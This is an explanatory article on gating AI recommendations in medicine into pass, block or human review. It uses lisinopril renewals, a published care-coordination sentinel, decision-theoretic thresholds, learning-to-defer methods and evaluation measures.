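# Pass, Block or Human Review: Three-Way Gating of AI Recommendations in Medicine

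## What pass, block and human review mean

Artificial intelligence systems in medicine read scans, draft orders, suggest diagnoses and, in a few places, renew prescriptions. Before a recommendation affects a patient, a step called the gate determines whether it goes ahead. The gate may be a doctor who looks at everything the AI produces, a set of software rules, or a mixture in which software picks out the cases a doctor has to see.

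A gate has three outcomes. A recommendation passes if it takes effect without a human checking it first. A blocked recommendation does not take effect. In human review, also known as escalation or deferral, a qualified person decides before the recommendation takes effect. If a doctor gets a copy of a renewal only after the pharmacy has filled it, the renewal has passed, even though the doctor may still catch a mistake.

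Sending every recommendation to human review may well be the safe choice for a new system, but reviewers have limited time. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue for keeping human review for high-risk or unresolved cases, because a system that raises many false alarms soon overloads reviewers. The boundaries between pass, block and review should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

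### Renewing an ACE inhibitor

Suppose a patient who has taken lisinopril for years asks for another 90 days' supply, and an AI system recommends renewing the prescription. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme involved in narrowing the blood vessels. In a real pilot in Utah, Doctronic's AI may renew the drugs listed in the company's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, which include lisinopril and three other ACE inhibitors.

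ACE inhibitors can impair the kidneys and raise potassium in the blood, which at high levels disturbs the heart's rhythm. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises British prescribers, therefore recommends yearly tests of potassium, sodium and kidney function for patients whose high blood pressure is stable on the drug. Its advice on high potassium starts at 5.0 millimoles per litre. If this patient's tests eight months ago showed potassium of 4.3 and steady kidney function, and no new drug or diagnosis has appeared since, the renewal can pass without human review because a doctor would have nothing to add.

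Now suppose the record shows that the patient is pregnant. The US label, RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), carries a boxed warning to stop the drug as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected, because it can injure or kill the fetus. The gate should block. It should also block if the patient has had angioedema (a dangerous swelling of the face, tongue or throat) from an earlier ACE inhibitor, or has taken the heart drug sacubitril within the previous 36 hours, since the label lists both as contraindications. Any one of these facts is enough to block, even if the patient's blood results are good.

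A request to renew an ACE inhibitor for a patient with a potassium of 5.4 goes to human review, because someone has to judge whether to repeat the test, change something else or carry on. For results from 5.0 to 5.9 in a patient with high blood pressure, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service tells prescribers to look for other causes and to stop or cut back other drugs that may be contributing, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers. If the level stays up, they should lower the dose of the ACE inhibitor and check again within a week. The reading may also be falsely high. West Hampshire CCG's *Changes in kidney function and serum potassium during ACEI/ARB/diuretic treatment* (2023) lists a clenched fist, a tourniquet left on too long and a slow trip to the laboratory in cold weather as possible causes.

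The boundaries of these bands differ between policies. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises stopping the drug and getting urgent specialist advice when potassium is above 6.0, whereas West Hampshire CCG bases the decision between 6.0 and 6.4 on the patient's condition and sends patients to hospital from 6.5. A reading of 6.2 is therefore a block under the first policy and arguably a review under the second. The boundaries also depend on why the drug was prescribed. In heart failure, which lisinopril also treats, the NHS service advises stopping at readings between 5.5 and 6.0, so a gate needs the reason for the prescription to interpret a potassium of 5.7.

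Finally, suppose the last blood test was three years ago. We cannot tell from the available data whether the renewal is sound, though the AI's recommendation may still be right and the patient may be well. This finding is called insufficient information. It is a reason for choosing one of the three outcomes, not a fourth outcome, because the patient still either gets the tablets or does not.

### When the record does not settle the question

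Gaps like this are routine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full medical record with the pharmacy dispensing record on which an AI renewal may have to rely. The dispensing record does not reliably contain creatinine (a measure of kidney function), electrolytes such as potassium, or a recent pregnancy. These facts distinguished the four versions of the lisinopril patient. In a dispensing record, all four could look identical because each collects the same tablets every three months.

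When a gate lacks the facts it needs, it can request more information, send the case to a person, or withhold the recommendation. The Office's proposals for riskier drugs in the same pilot include all three responses. Before each refill, patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bruising, bleeding and planned procedures, and a yes to any of them would send the request to a physician. These drugs would also need current laboratory values on file before release, so a missing result would delay the refill. The proposals do not cover ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril. The Office describes the pilot's list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with the lisinopril label's call for periodic checks of potassium and kidney function.

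The right response depends on how quickly the missing fact can be obtained and how waiting would affect the patient. Some gaps can be filled by asking the patient, while others need a blood test. A patient with a month of tablets left can have the test first. If the tablets ran out yesterday, a doctor needs to decide today, and might prescribe a short supply while the test is under way. If no doctor is available, the system should not issue the prescription, and it should tell the patient where else to go.

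The gate must not treat the blank as a normal result and pass the renewal. Nobody reviews a passed case before it takes effect, so nobody would catch the gap in time. Such a gate would also pass more prescriptions when it had less data. If the laboratory feed broke down, it would treat every patient's potassium as normal. Patients without recent tests are also unlikely to be a random sample, since some will have lost touch with their doctor, which is a reason to check them more carefully.

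The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a serious argument against requiring an AI to have a complete record, since ordinary care often relies on limited information. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and most US states let pharmacists issue an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. In Utah that refill can be a 30-day supply. Refusing a refill can also harm patients, and the Office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication.

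The Office itself concedes part of the reply. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor has the patient in front of them, and changes since the last visit matter most in long-term treatment. For example, a critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but Doctronic's system cannot.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because how much information is sufficient depends on the recommendation. A health authority could decide that a 30-day bridging supply of lisinopril needs no recent blood test while a 90-day renewal does. The gate would then have enough information to pass the bridging supply, and the authority would have taken responsibility for that choice. This differs from software that passes the same supply by treating a missing test result as normal.

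### Withholding the output and refusing the action

The word "block" covers two events with different consequences. In the first, the gate withholds the AI's output and care continues without it. For example, the AI might recommend renewing lisinopril and cite a hospital policy that does not exist. The gate discards the recommendation, and the request joins the doctor's ordinary queue, as it would have without the AI. Lisinopril may still be the right drug for the patient.

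In the second, the gate stops the clinical action. The pregnant patient's renewal is an example, because the objection is to the drug and would apply equally if a doctor had written the order. A hard stop in hospital ordering software, an alert that the clinician cannot dismiss, works this way.

Wrongly withholding an output leaves the patient with the care they would have had without the AI, but wrongly refusing an action leaves them without treatment. Even after a correct refusal, the pregnant patient still has high blood pressure and needs a different drug, so a refusal has to reach someone who can act on it.

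### Where imaging results fit

AI systems that read scans usually describe their results in terms other than pass, block and human review. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical arrangement, in which two thresholds on the AI's score divide mammograms into confidently normal, uncertain and confidently suspicious.

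A mammogram that the AI confidently rates as suspicious should go to human review with priority. The AI's recommendation is to examine the woman further, so blocking it would mean ignoring a probable cancer. In the design of Leibig and colleagues, uncertain and suspicious exams both go to a radiologist, who does not see how the AI classified them. A safety net then adds a warning for the exams that the AI rated confidently suspicious. A case can therefore go to human review while the AI's output is withheld, as happens with the uncertain exams.

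A scan that the AI confidently labels normal counts as a pass only if no human reads it. The recommendation that then takes effect is to do nothing until the next screening round. A wrong pass is hard to spot because there is no prescription for a pharmacist to query. Where radiologists still read every exam, the "normal" tag is only advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in the German programme. In the group whose radiologists used the AI, 8,032 exams tagged normal still went to a consensus conference for further evaluation, and 20 of those women turned out to have breast cancer.

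### A published gate, step by step

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, set out a full design for a gate. It is meant for the coordination of care: referrals, discharge arrangements, follow-up. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program, the sentinel, compares the proposal with a frozen copy of the patient's data and with the hospital's written rules. The model cannot execute anything itself. The sentinel runs five checks in a fixed order:

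1. Scope, privacy and permissions: whether the AI may take this kind of action for this patient at all.
2. Evidence: every claim needs a pointer to its source. A lisinopril renewal that described the potassium as normal without linking to a test result would fail here.
3. Pathway and policy: the prerequisites and prohibitions that the institution has written down. Pregnancy would stop the renewal at this point, provided that someone had encoded the rule.
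4. Completeness and consistency: whether the proposal contains everything needed to carry it out and does not contradict itself.
5. Risk tier and accountability: whether the action has a named human owner and the sign-offs that its risk requires.

The lisinopril cases are illustrations, because Wu and colleagues wrote working rules only for moving hospital patients to skilled nursing facilities. The sentinel runs its checks in sequence and stops at the first failure. It can therefore send a proposal back to correct an unsupported claim before it checks the rule that prohibits the action, so the prohibition is detected only on the next attempt.

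The checks end in one of four verdicts, which do not line up neatly with the three outcomes.

| Verdict | What follows | Corresponding outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system may carry out the action | Pass, if the task needs no human sign-off; otherwise human review |
| Revise | The proposal goes back with an instruction, such as to obtain a missing form | None yet; a request for data or a correction |
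| Veto | The action does not go ahead, and a named reviewer receives the case | Block, by refusing the action |
| Escalate | A named person decides | Human review |

Approval counts as a pass only at the highest of the design's three levels of autonomy, which is limited to defined, low-risk administrative tasks. At the lowest level the system drafts actions but executes none, and at the middle level a person approves every action. In the paper's worked example, the outcome is "revise" because a referral to a nursing facility lacked a mandatory screening form. The sentinel returned the referral with an instruction to attach the form and drafted a task for staff to complete the form.

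Under this design, unresolved uncertainty can never lead to approval. A condition such as "the patient's circulation is unstable" can be true, false or unresolved. If software has to infer the answer from free text and its confidence is below a cut-off, 0.9 by default, the condition counts as unresolved. Unresolved administrative questions go to a care navigator and high-risk clinical ones to a clinician. A hospital may adjust the cut-off within limits, but the system rejects any configuration that omits the rule against approval under uncertainty. The gate also authorises nothing if it cannot verify its policy version or write to its log.

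The protection depends, however, on how "unknown" is defined. In Wu and colleagues' example, circulation is unstable if the patient has had low blood pressure for more than 15 minutes, is receiving an infusion of a drug to raise it, or has high blood lactate. The condition is unknown if blood pressure is missing and no infusion data exist. Read literally, these definitions would class a patient with no blood pressure reading, no lactate result and a record showing no infusion as neither unstable nor unknown. The sentinel would then have no uncertainty to act on, even though two of the three facts are missing.

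Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on retrospective hospital records and synthetic patients, not in live care. They also planted faults in proposals, and the right check fired for 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records. Because the team derived these faults from the checks, the results are weak evidence of how well the system catches errors that arise naturally. In the main run of 674 transactions, the sentinel approved none. The records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information that the rules required, and only about a fifth of the escalated cases involved a violation serious enough for a hard block. The rule about uncertainty held throughout, but it would also hold for a gate that never approves anything. The team has not yet measured how the system behaves when a case deserves to pass. The trial planned at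 Duke University will not measure unsupervised passes either, because a person will sign off on every action that reaches the outside world.

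## The theory of when each outcome costs least

In Wu and colleagues' main run, the sentinel approved nothing, so it let no unsafe proposal through. Such a gate can still be bad, because patients wait for treatment they should have had and staff spend time on cases that were fine. To weigh these harms against the harm of a wrong pass, a designer can assign a loss to each possible result, calculate the average loss of passing, blocking and reviewing a given recommendation, and choose the option with the lowest average.

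### Two thresholds from a table of losses

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is safe, and suppose the losses are these:

| | The recommendation is safe | The recommendation is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 100 |
| Block | 10 | 0 |
| Human review | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary. Passing an unsafe renewal is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, and a review takes a little of the doctor's and patient's time. We assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so a review has a loss of 2 whether or not the renewal is safe.

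If a recommendation has probability p of being safe, passing it has an average loss of 100 × (1 − p) and blocking it has an average loss of 10 × p. Review has a fixed loss of 2. At p = 0.95, passing has an average loss of 5 and blocking 9.5, so review is the best choice. Passing has a lower average loss than review when 100 × (1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.98, and blocking does when 10 × p < 2, or p < 0.20. Recommendations with p between 0.20 and 0.98 go to review.

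This band exists only if a review costs less than about 9.1. Without a reviewer, the gate would switch from blocking to passing at p = 100/110, or about 0.91, where each choice costs about 9.1. At any other value of p, the better of the two costs less, so a review that costs more than about 9.1 is never the best option. A recommendation that is 85% likely to be safe would then be blocked.

If passing an unsafe recommendation costs a, blocking a safe one costs b and a review costs r, the gate should pass a recommendation when its probability of being safe is above 1 − r/a and block it when that probability is below r/b. Recommendations between these thresholds go to review, and this range exists only when r is less than ab/(a + b).

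### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this kind of rule for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprints the two main papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow let the machine reject a character as too ambiguous to read instead of naming it. Each combination of true character and decision had its own loss, since reading a four as a nine might do more damage than reading it as an asterisk. The best machine calculates the average loss of every available decision and chooses the one with the smallest, which is the calculation above with more columns in the table.

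*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) treats the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. The machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

With costs of 2, 0 and 100, t is 0.02 and the machine accepts its best guess when that guess has a probability above 0.98, the same as the pass threshold in the example. If wrongly blocking a safe recommendation also cost 100, the gate would block only below 0.02. The example's block threshold is 0.20 because it treats a wrong block as a less serious mistake, which requires the separate losses of the 1957 paper.

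Chow also proved that the error rate among accepted cases cannot exceed t. If t is 2%, every accepted case has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, so their average is at most 2%, and usually well below it.

The threshold also determines how many reviews it takes to prevent one more error. A case right at 0.98 has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, so the hospital has to review 50 such cases to prevent one error. At 2 each, those reviews cost 100, the same as the loss they prevent. In the most ambiguous cases, the AI is wrong almost half the time, so about two reviews prevent one error. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would mean 200 reviews for each further error prevented. Chow remarked that this matched practical experience, in which eliminating the last few errors took an excessive number of rejections.

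### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The same structure also arose in medicine, from a different problem. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

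This model suits a gate better than Chow's in one respect, because it allows for test errors. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, writes the expected cost of testing as the sum of the costs of the test, of wrongly clearing some patients, and of wrongly flagging others. The same formula applies to review by a human.

Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of unsafe recommendations and rejects 5% of safe ones. The average loss of a review is now

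2 + (0.20 × 100 × (1 − p)) + (0.05 × 10 × p) = 22 − 19.5p.

The loss from review equals the loss from passing, 100 × (1 − p), when p = 78/80.5, or about 0.97. It equals the loss from blocking, 10 × p, when p = 22/29.5, or about 0.75. Review is therefore best only when p is between about 0.75 and 0.97.

With a fallible reviewer, the upper threshold hardly moves, but the lower one rises from 0.20 to 0.75. For a recommendation that is as likely to be safe as unsafe, review by a perfect reviewer costs 2 and blocking costs 5. Review by the fallible reviewer costs 12.25 on average, mostly because that reviewer approves some unsafe recommendations. In this example, the gate should therefore block the most doubtful cases rather than send them to a person. The review band also disappears once the reviewer's time costs more than about 6.8, down from 9.1 with a perfect reviewer.

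How well this applies to a real clinic depends on what a block means there. If the gate only withholds the AI's output, the loss of 10 represents the wait in the doctor's ordinary queue. If the gate refuses the drug outright and nobody follows up, 10 is probably too low.

### Three-way decisions and identical records

The computer scientist Y. Y. Yao developed a general theory of three-way decisions from rough sets, which are a way of describing a category when the recorded facts cannot separate all its members from non-members. For example, the pharmacy dispensing record does not distinguish the four lisinopril patients from one another, so any rule that uses only that record has to treat them alike. In such a group, p is the fraction of patients for whom renewal is safe. The rule accepts the whole group if p is high enough, rejects it if p is low enough, and otherwise defers.

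Yao's University of Regina page, *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, describes the two thresholds as tolerances for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, with values determined by the losses from each decision. The calculation uses six losses, one for each of the three outcomes when the recommendation is safe and one for each when it is unsafe. With the fallible reviewer, the average loss from review is 2.5 if the recommendation is safe and 22 if it is unsafe. Passing an unsafe recommendation loses 78 more than reviewing it, and passing a safe one loses 2.5 less, so the upper threshold is 78/(78 + 2.5), or 0.97 as before. Reviewing an unsafe recommendation loses 22 more than blocking it, and reviewing a safe one loses 7.5 less, so the lower threshold is 22/(22 + 7.5), or 0.75. The same method works if blocking an unsafe recommendation also carries a loss,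 as it would for the pregnant patient who still needs treatment for her blood pressure.

The middle option in this theory need not involve a person. *A three-way approach for protein function classification* (Ur Rehman, Azam and colleagues, 2017) sorts yeast proteins by function and, when the evidence about a protein is inconclusive, defers the decision until there is more information. With more kinds of biological information about each protein, the system deferred fewer of them at a similar level of accuracy. Chow's rejected characters likewise went either for a rescan or for manual inspection. Gathering more information and asking a person are very different ways for a medical gate to handle a doubtful case, and the losses can help choose between them.

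### When more data beats all three outcomes

A new fact has value to a gate if it can change the outcome. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and it equals the loss of the best outcome available now minus the average loss of the best outcome once the fact is known. If this value is larger than the loss from getting the fact, including the loss from waiting for it, the gate should get the fact first.

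Suppose a lisinopril renewal has p = 0.90 because the last blood test is missing. A new test would be normal in 85% of such patients, raising p to 0.99, and abnormal in the other 15%, lowering it to 0.39. With a perfect reviewer, the best choice without a new test is review, at a loss of 2. With the test, the gate can pass the renewal after a normal result, at a loss of 1, and send it to review after an abnormal one, at a loss of 2. The average loss is then 1.15, so the test is worth doing if it adds a loss of less than 0.85.

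With the fallible reviewer, reviewing the case without the blood test result gives a loss of 4.45. If the test is done first, a normal result again lets the gate pass the renewal at a loss of 1. After an abnormal result, the best choice is to block, at a loss of 3.9. The average loss with the test is about 1.4, so the test reduces the loss by about 3.0, more than three times as much as before. This is a reason to fetch missing results before asking a tired or hurried doctor for an opinion. The doctor would also judge the case better with the result, which the calculation leaves out.

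A test that moves p from 0.90 to either 0.85 or 0.95 has no value for either gate, because the case goes to review whatever the result. Delay can also remove the advantage of testing. If waiting for the laboratory would add a loss of 4, the gate should send the case straight to review under either version of the reviewer.

Insufficient information therefore differs from a middling probability. Two patients can both have p = 0.90, one because a potassium result is missing and the other because a complete record leaves a 10% risk that no available test would resolve. Passing, blocking and reviewing each have the same expected loss for both patients, but only the first benefits from a blood test. A gate given only p cannot distinguish them. Its input must also include which facts are missing and how much each could change the estimate.

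### Blocks that are fixed rules

The hospital does not need to estimate the probability that renewing lisinopril is safe for a pregnant patient. Even if that probability were as high as 1%, blocking would have an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 2 for a perfect review and 99 for passing. No plausible change to the losses would alter the choice, so the hospital may as well make it a rule to block lisinopril whenever the patient is pregnant.

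A rule also protects against errors in the estimate. A model that adds up evidence into a single score might let excellent blood results outweigh the pregnancy. Its training data may include few pregnant patients on ACE inhibitors, since doctors avoid prescribing them during pregnancy. The harm is also much larger than in the example, and if injuring a fetus has a loss of 10,000, the pass threshold rises to 0.9998. A hospital would need about 15,000 passed cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among passed cases was below 2 in 10,000, whereas anyone can check a written rule against the drug's label in a minute.

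The rule depends on the accuracy of the fact that triggers it. Suppose a third of the pregnancy entries in a record system are for pregnancies that have ended, and the renewal is safe for those patients. Then p is about 0.33 for a patient with a pregnancy entry, and blocking costs 3.3, more than a perfect review. Asking the patient costs less than either. A hospital should therefore block the renewal only when a current pregnancy is confirmed, and ask the patient when the entry is old.

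### If the probabilities are wrong

All of these thresholds assume calibration, meaning that about 98% of recommendations with a stated p of 0.98 are safe. Suppose an overconfident system gives a p of 0.985 to a group of renewals of which only 95% are safe. The gate passes them at an average loss of 5, when a perfect review would have meant a loss of 2. Errors far from a threshold don't change the outcome. For example, a gate with a perfect reviewer sends a case to review whether the system gives it a p of 0.5 or 0.6. The system therefore needs to be well calibrated near the thresholds, which at the top end means distinguishing 95% from 98%.

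Under Chow's theory, if the probabilities are right, the error rate among passed cases is the average of 1 − p over those cases. A hospital whose passed cases averaged 0.992 could therefore report an error rate of 0.8% without checking any of them. Fukunaga and Kessell's *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972) found that this method underestimated the actual error when designers had to estimate the system's parameters from data, as they nearly always do. This underestimation depended on the number of training cases per measured feature. A medical gate's thresholds should therefore be checked on recorded cases where the right answer is known.

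A gate that learns from live use gets little feedback on the cases it passes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question itself or hands it to an expert. The gate receives a measure of the model's confidence, such as how many of several attempts gave the same answer, and has to learn how often each level of confidence goes with a correct answer. It finds out the right answer only for the questions handed to the expert. If the model happens to do well on the first few questions at some confidence level, a gate that trusts the running average will start accepting every answer at that level. It then gets no more feedback at that level, so it never corrects its estimate.

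As a remedy, the algorithm deliberately assumes the lowest accuracy that the expert's answers so far have not ruled out. Before any feedback, that figure is zero, so the gate tends to send cases to the expert. Under its formula, in a run of 1,000 questions, 20 correct answers out of 20 support an accuracy of only about 0.64, and reaching 0.98 would take roughly 440 correct answers in a row. Clinics get some feedback on passed cases, when a pharmacist queries a prescription or a patient falls ill, but it arrives late and misses a lot. A hospital could also send a random sample of cases that the gate would otherwise pass to review, to keep learning.

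### If the losses are uncertain

Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the losses a main difficulty in applying Yao's model. In medicine it may be the hardest part, because somebody has to decide how many delayed renewals are as bad as one injured patient.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* includes a table of this kind for a doctor deciding whether to intervene on a predicted risk of disease. It assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening lowers the cost by 80 if the patient has the disease and raises it by 5 if not, so the doctor should intervene when the risk is above 5/85, or about 6%. If treatment helped only half as much, lowering the cost by 40, the threshold would rise to about 11%. The software's threshold therefore reflects a judgment about how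 well treatment works and how much an unneeded intervention matters, even if it looks like a technical setting.

The table shows how sensitive the renewal example is to the loss from passing an unsafe recommendation. It gives the range of p in which review is best for different values of that loss, with the other losses held fixed.

| Loss from passing an unsafe recommendation | Review band, perfect reviewer | Review band, fallible reviewer |
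|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 to 0.998 | 0.96 to 0.997 |

With a perfect reviewer, increasing the harm from an unsafe pass only sends more cases to review, but with a reviewer who approves one in five unsafe recommendations, it also moves many cases from review to block. When an unsafe pass would be catastrophic, such a reviewer offers poor protection, and the gate should send them only recommendations that are very probably safe already. This assumes that a wrong block still has a cost of only 10. That figure is far too low for a patient who would come to serious harm without the drug, and raising it widens the review band downwards again.

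The clinic pays for the reviewer's time, while most of the harm from an unsafe pass falls on the patient. A clinic that sets its own thresholds therefore has some incentive to overstate the cost of review and understate the harm to patients, which is a reason to publish the table of losses along with the thresholds.

### Learning to defer

Reviewers are better at some cases than others, but this section has so far assumed the same error rates for every case. Take two recommendations, both 90% likely to be safe. The first raises a question about drug interactions, where the reviewer misses 5% of unsafe recommendations. The second depends on a subtle heart tracing, where the same reviewer misses 80%. If the reviewer still rejects 5% of safe recommendations, a review costs about 3 in the first case and about 10.5 in the second. Blocking costs 9 in both, so the first recommendation should go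 to the reviewer, and the second should be blocked or sent to someone else.

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate such differences from data. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard objective. For each case x, a gating function g(x) is the probability that the AI makes the decision, and training minimises the average of

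g(x) × [AI is wrong] + (1 − g(x)) × [human is wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The developers need a set of cases with the correct answer and the human's own answer. Because the brackets jump from 0 to 1, the usual method of training by small adjustments does not work on them directly, and developers substitute a smoother function. Some methods train the AI and the gate together, while others train them separately.

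The result differs from Chow's rule. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right on a scan and the radiologist has a 60% chance, the gate leaves the scan to the AI, even though the AI is quite unsure. If the AI has a 95% chance and the radiologist 99%, the gate defers to the radiologist. The objective above doesn't account for the human's time, so in practice developers add a penalty for using it or limit how many cases the human gets. The objective also has no option to block, so either the AI's answer or the human's always stands. This matters for a medical gate because blocking is the safest choice for cases that both are likely to get wrong.

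Collecting human answers for training is expensive, but *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) concludes that developers can train good deferral rules with substantially fewer queries to experts. A gate trained on one radiologist also may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods that adapt to a new expert from a small set of that person's answers.

### Reviewers with limited time

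Most learning-to-defer methods assume that the human is equally accurate on the first case of the day and the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues cite a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, against a typical load of 50. Their gate counts the cases the person has already handled. The simulated expert's accuracy rises and then declines. In one version, it starts at 90%, reaches 100% early in the session and then falls towards 70%. The gate learned to use the expert when the expert helped most, and it was more accurate than earlier methods at any given share of cases left to the AI.

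The experiments used image collections and simulated fatigue, so they show that a gate can exploit a decline in accuracy that follows a regular curve. Experiments on people are needed to measure how fast real reviewers decline. In the renewal example, if fatigue raised the share of unsafe recommendations that the reviewer approves from 20% to 40%, the review band would shrink to between about 0.85 and 0.96, and it would vanish if the share reached about 73%. A gate that sends too much to review can itself cause this by tiring the reviewer, so a hospital has to choose the thresholds and the workload together. Zhang and colleagues' gate gives hard cases to the AI once the person is exhausted. A clinic could instead hold a non-urgent case until the next morning.

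Reviewers' availability also changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) allows for clinicians who are available only during their shifts and whose accuracy drifts, when the system learns only whether the decision-maker it chose was right. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), each decision-maker has a long-run workload limit, and the system learns which cases each one handles well as it assigns them. Earlier methods mostly learned assignment rules in advance from recorded decisions.

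Saketos and colleagues put the waiting line itself into the calculation. In their model every case in the expert's queue adds a cost at each time step, so the price of a referral includes the extra waiting it causes. The best rule is to defer when the AI's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

1 − (full cost of one more referral) / (cost of a wrong answer).

This is Chow's threshold with a referral penalty that changes with the backlog. They tested their algorithm on mathematics problems and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. In a run of 50,000 medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts could clear each referral before the next question arrived. When the experts were slower, it greatly reduced the extra loss from learning the AI's accuracy along the way. However, their model assumes that experts never make mistakes, and Zhang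 and colleagues' model of a tired expert has no queue, so neither fully represents a busy clinic, where both problems occur together.

Their formula for clearing a queue shows how quickly a backlog could shrink the review band in the renewal example. Suppose each waiting case costs 0.1 per time step and the perfect reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing one case in each step. With nine cases waiting, one more referral costs 4 in all, and the review band narrows from 0.20–0.98 to 0.40–0.96. With 35 waiting, it costs 9.2 and the band disappears. New arrivals would raise the true cost further.

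When the queue in Saketos and colleagues' model is full, the system accepts every AI answer because it has no other option. A medical gate can avoid this by keeping the option to block. With no review available, the renewal gate would pass recommendations above 0.91 and block the rest.

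## What is lost when three outcomes are scored as right or wrong

A gate that follows the thresholds above sends a doubtful renewal to a doctor when the expected harm of a mistake outweighs the burden of a review. Accuracy, the usual measure of an AI system, is the share of cases the system got right. It doesn't account for the choice to refer, because a case waiting for a doctor is neither right nor wrong.

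Suppose two gating systems each handle the same 1,000 recommendations, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. System A sends none of them to human review, while System B sends a quarter.

| | A: safe | A: unsafe | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 880 | 40 | 698 | 2 |
| Block | 20 | 60 | 2 | 48 |
| Human review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50 |

System A passes 880 safe recommendations and blocks 60 unsafe ones, so its accuracy is 94%. System B gets 746 cases right and sends 250 to human review, so its accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores the reviewed cases. If a review counts as a wrong answer, B scores 74.6%. If the evaluator drops the reviewed cases, B scores 746 out of 750, or 99.5%. Neither figure shows that A let through 20 times as many unsafe recommendations, or that B needs 250 reviews.

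Both ways of scoring B also give absurd results for simpler gates. Software that passed every recommendation without checking it would score 90%, well above B's 74.6%, because 90% of the recommendations are safe. If the calculation leaves out reviews, a gate that passes one obviously safe case and sends the other 999 to a doctor scores 100%.

The losses from the renewal example give a clearer comparison. With a loss of 100 for an unsafe pass, 10 for a wrong block and 2 for a review by a perfect reviewer, A's total loss is 4,200 and B's is 720. Sending all 1,000 cases to review would give a total loss of 2,000, less than half of A's. A does better than B only if the loss for an unsafe pass is below about 8.4, which is less than the loss for a wrong block.

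### The measures a three-way gate needs

The same counts yield a set of measures that keep the three outcomes apart.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass share | 92% | 70% |
| Error rate among passed cases | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of all unsafe recommendations that passed | 40% | 2% |
| Wrongful blocks (share of all safe recommendations) | 20 (2.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Reviews of safe recommendations | 0 | 200 |
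| Reviews of unsafe recommendations | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong passes and wrong blocks that no reviewer saw | 60 | 4 |

The error rate among passed cases matters most to patients, but it depends on the mix of cases. If gate A moved to a clinic where 200 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and handled safe and unsafe ones as before, its error rate would rise from 4.3% to about 9.3%. The share of unsafe recommendations that pass would stay at 40%, so an evaluator should report both figures. Measuring the error rate precisely also takes many cases. Two errors in 700 passed cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 1.0%.

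Wrongful blocks need two counts, one for withheld outputs and one for refused actions, because the second kind can leave a patient untreated.

Over-escalation is hard to count because a review can be justified even when the recommendation turns out to be safe. B sent 250 cases to review, and 200 of them were safe. If the gate could not tell these cases apart, each had an 80% chance of being safe, and the average penalty would be 20 for passing a case, 8 for blocking it and 2 for reviewing it. All 250 reviews were then justified, even though four out of five ended with the doctor approving the renewal. Similarly, a case can be under-escalated even if the patient turns out to be fine. A gate that passes lisinopril with no potassium result on file, for example, should have sent the case to review. Hospitals can measure both kinds of error by having clinicians read a sample of cases as the gate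 saw them, without the outcome, and say which ones needed a person.

The evaluator also has to track the final outcome of each reviewed case. The fallible reviewer from the renewal example would approve 10 of the 50 unsafe recommendations that B sends to review and reject 10 of the 200 safe ones. Twelve unsafe recommendations would then reach patients through B and 40 through A, so A would let through a little over three times as many as B, not 20 times as many. B's total loss would rise to 1,820, still less than half of A's.

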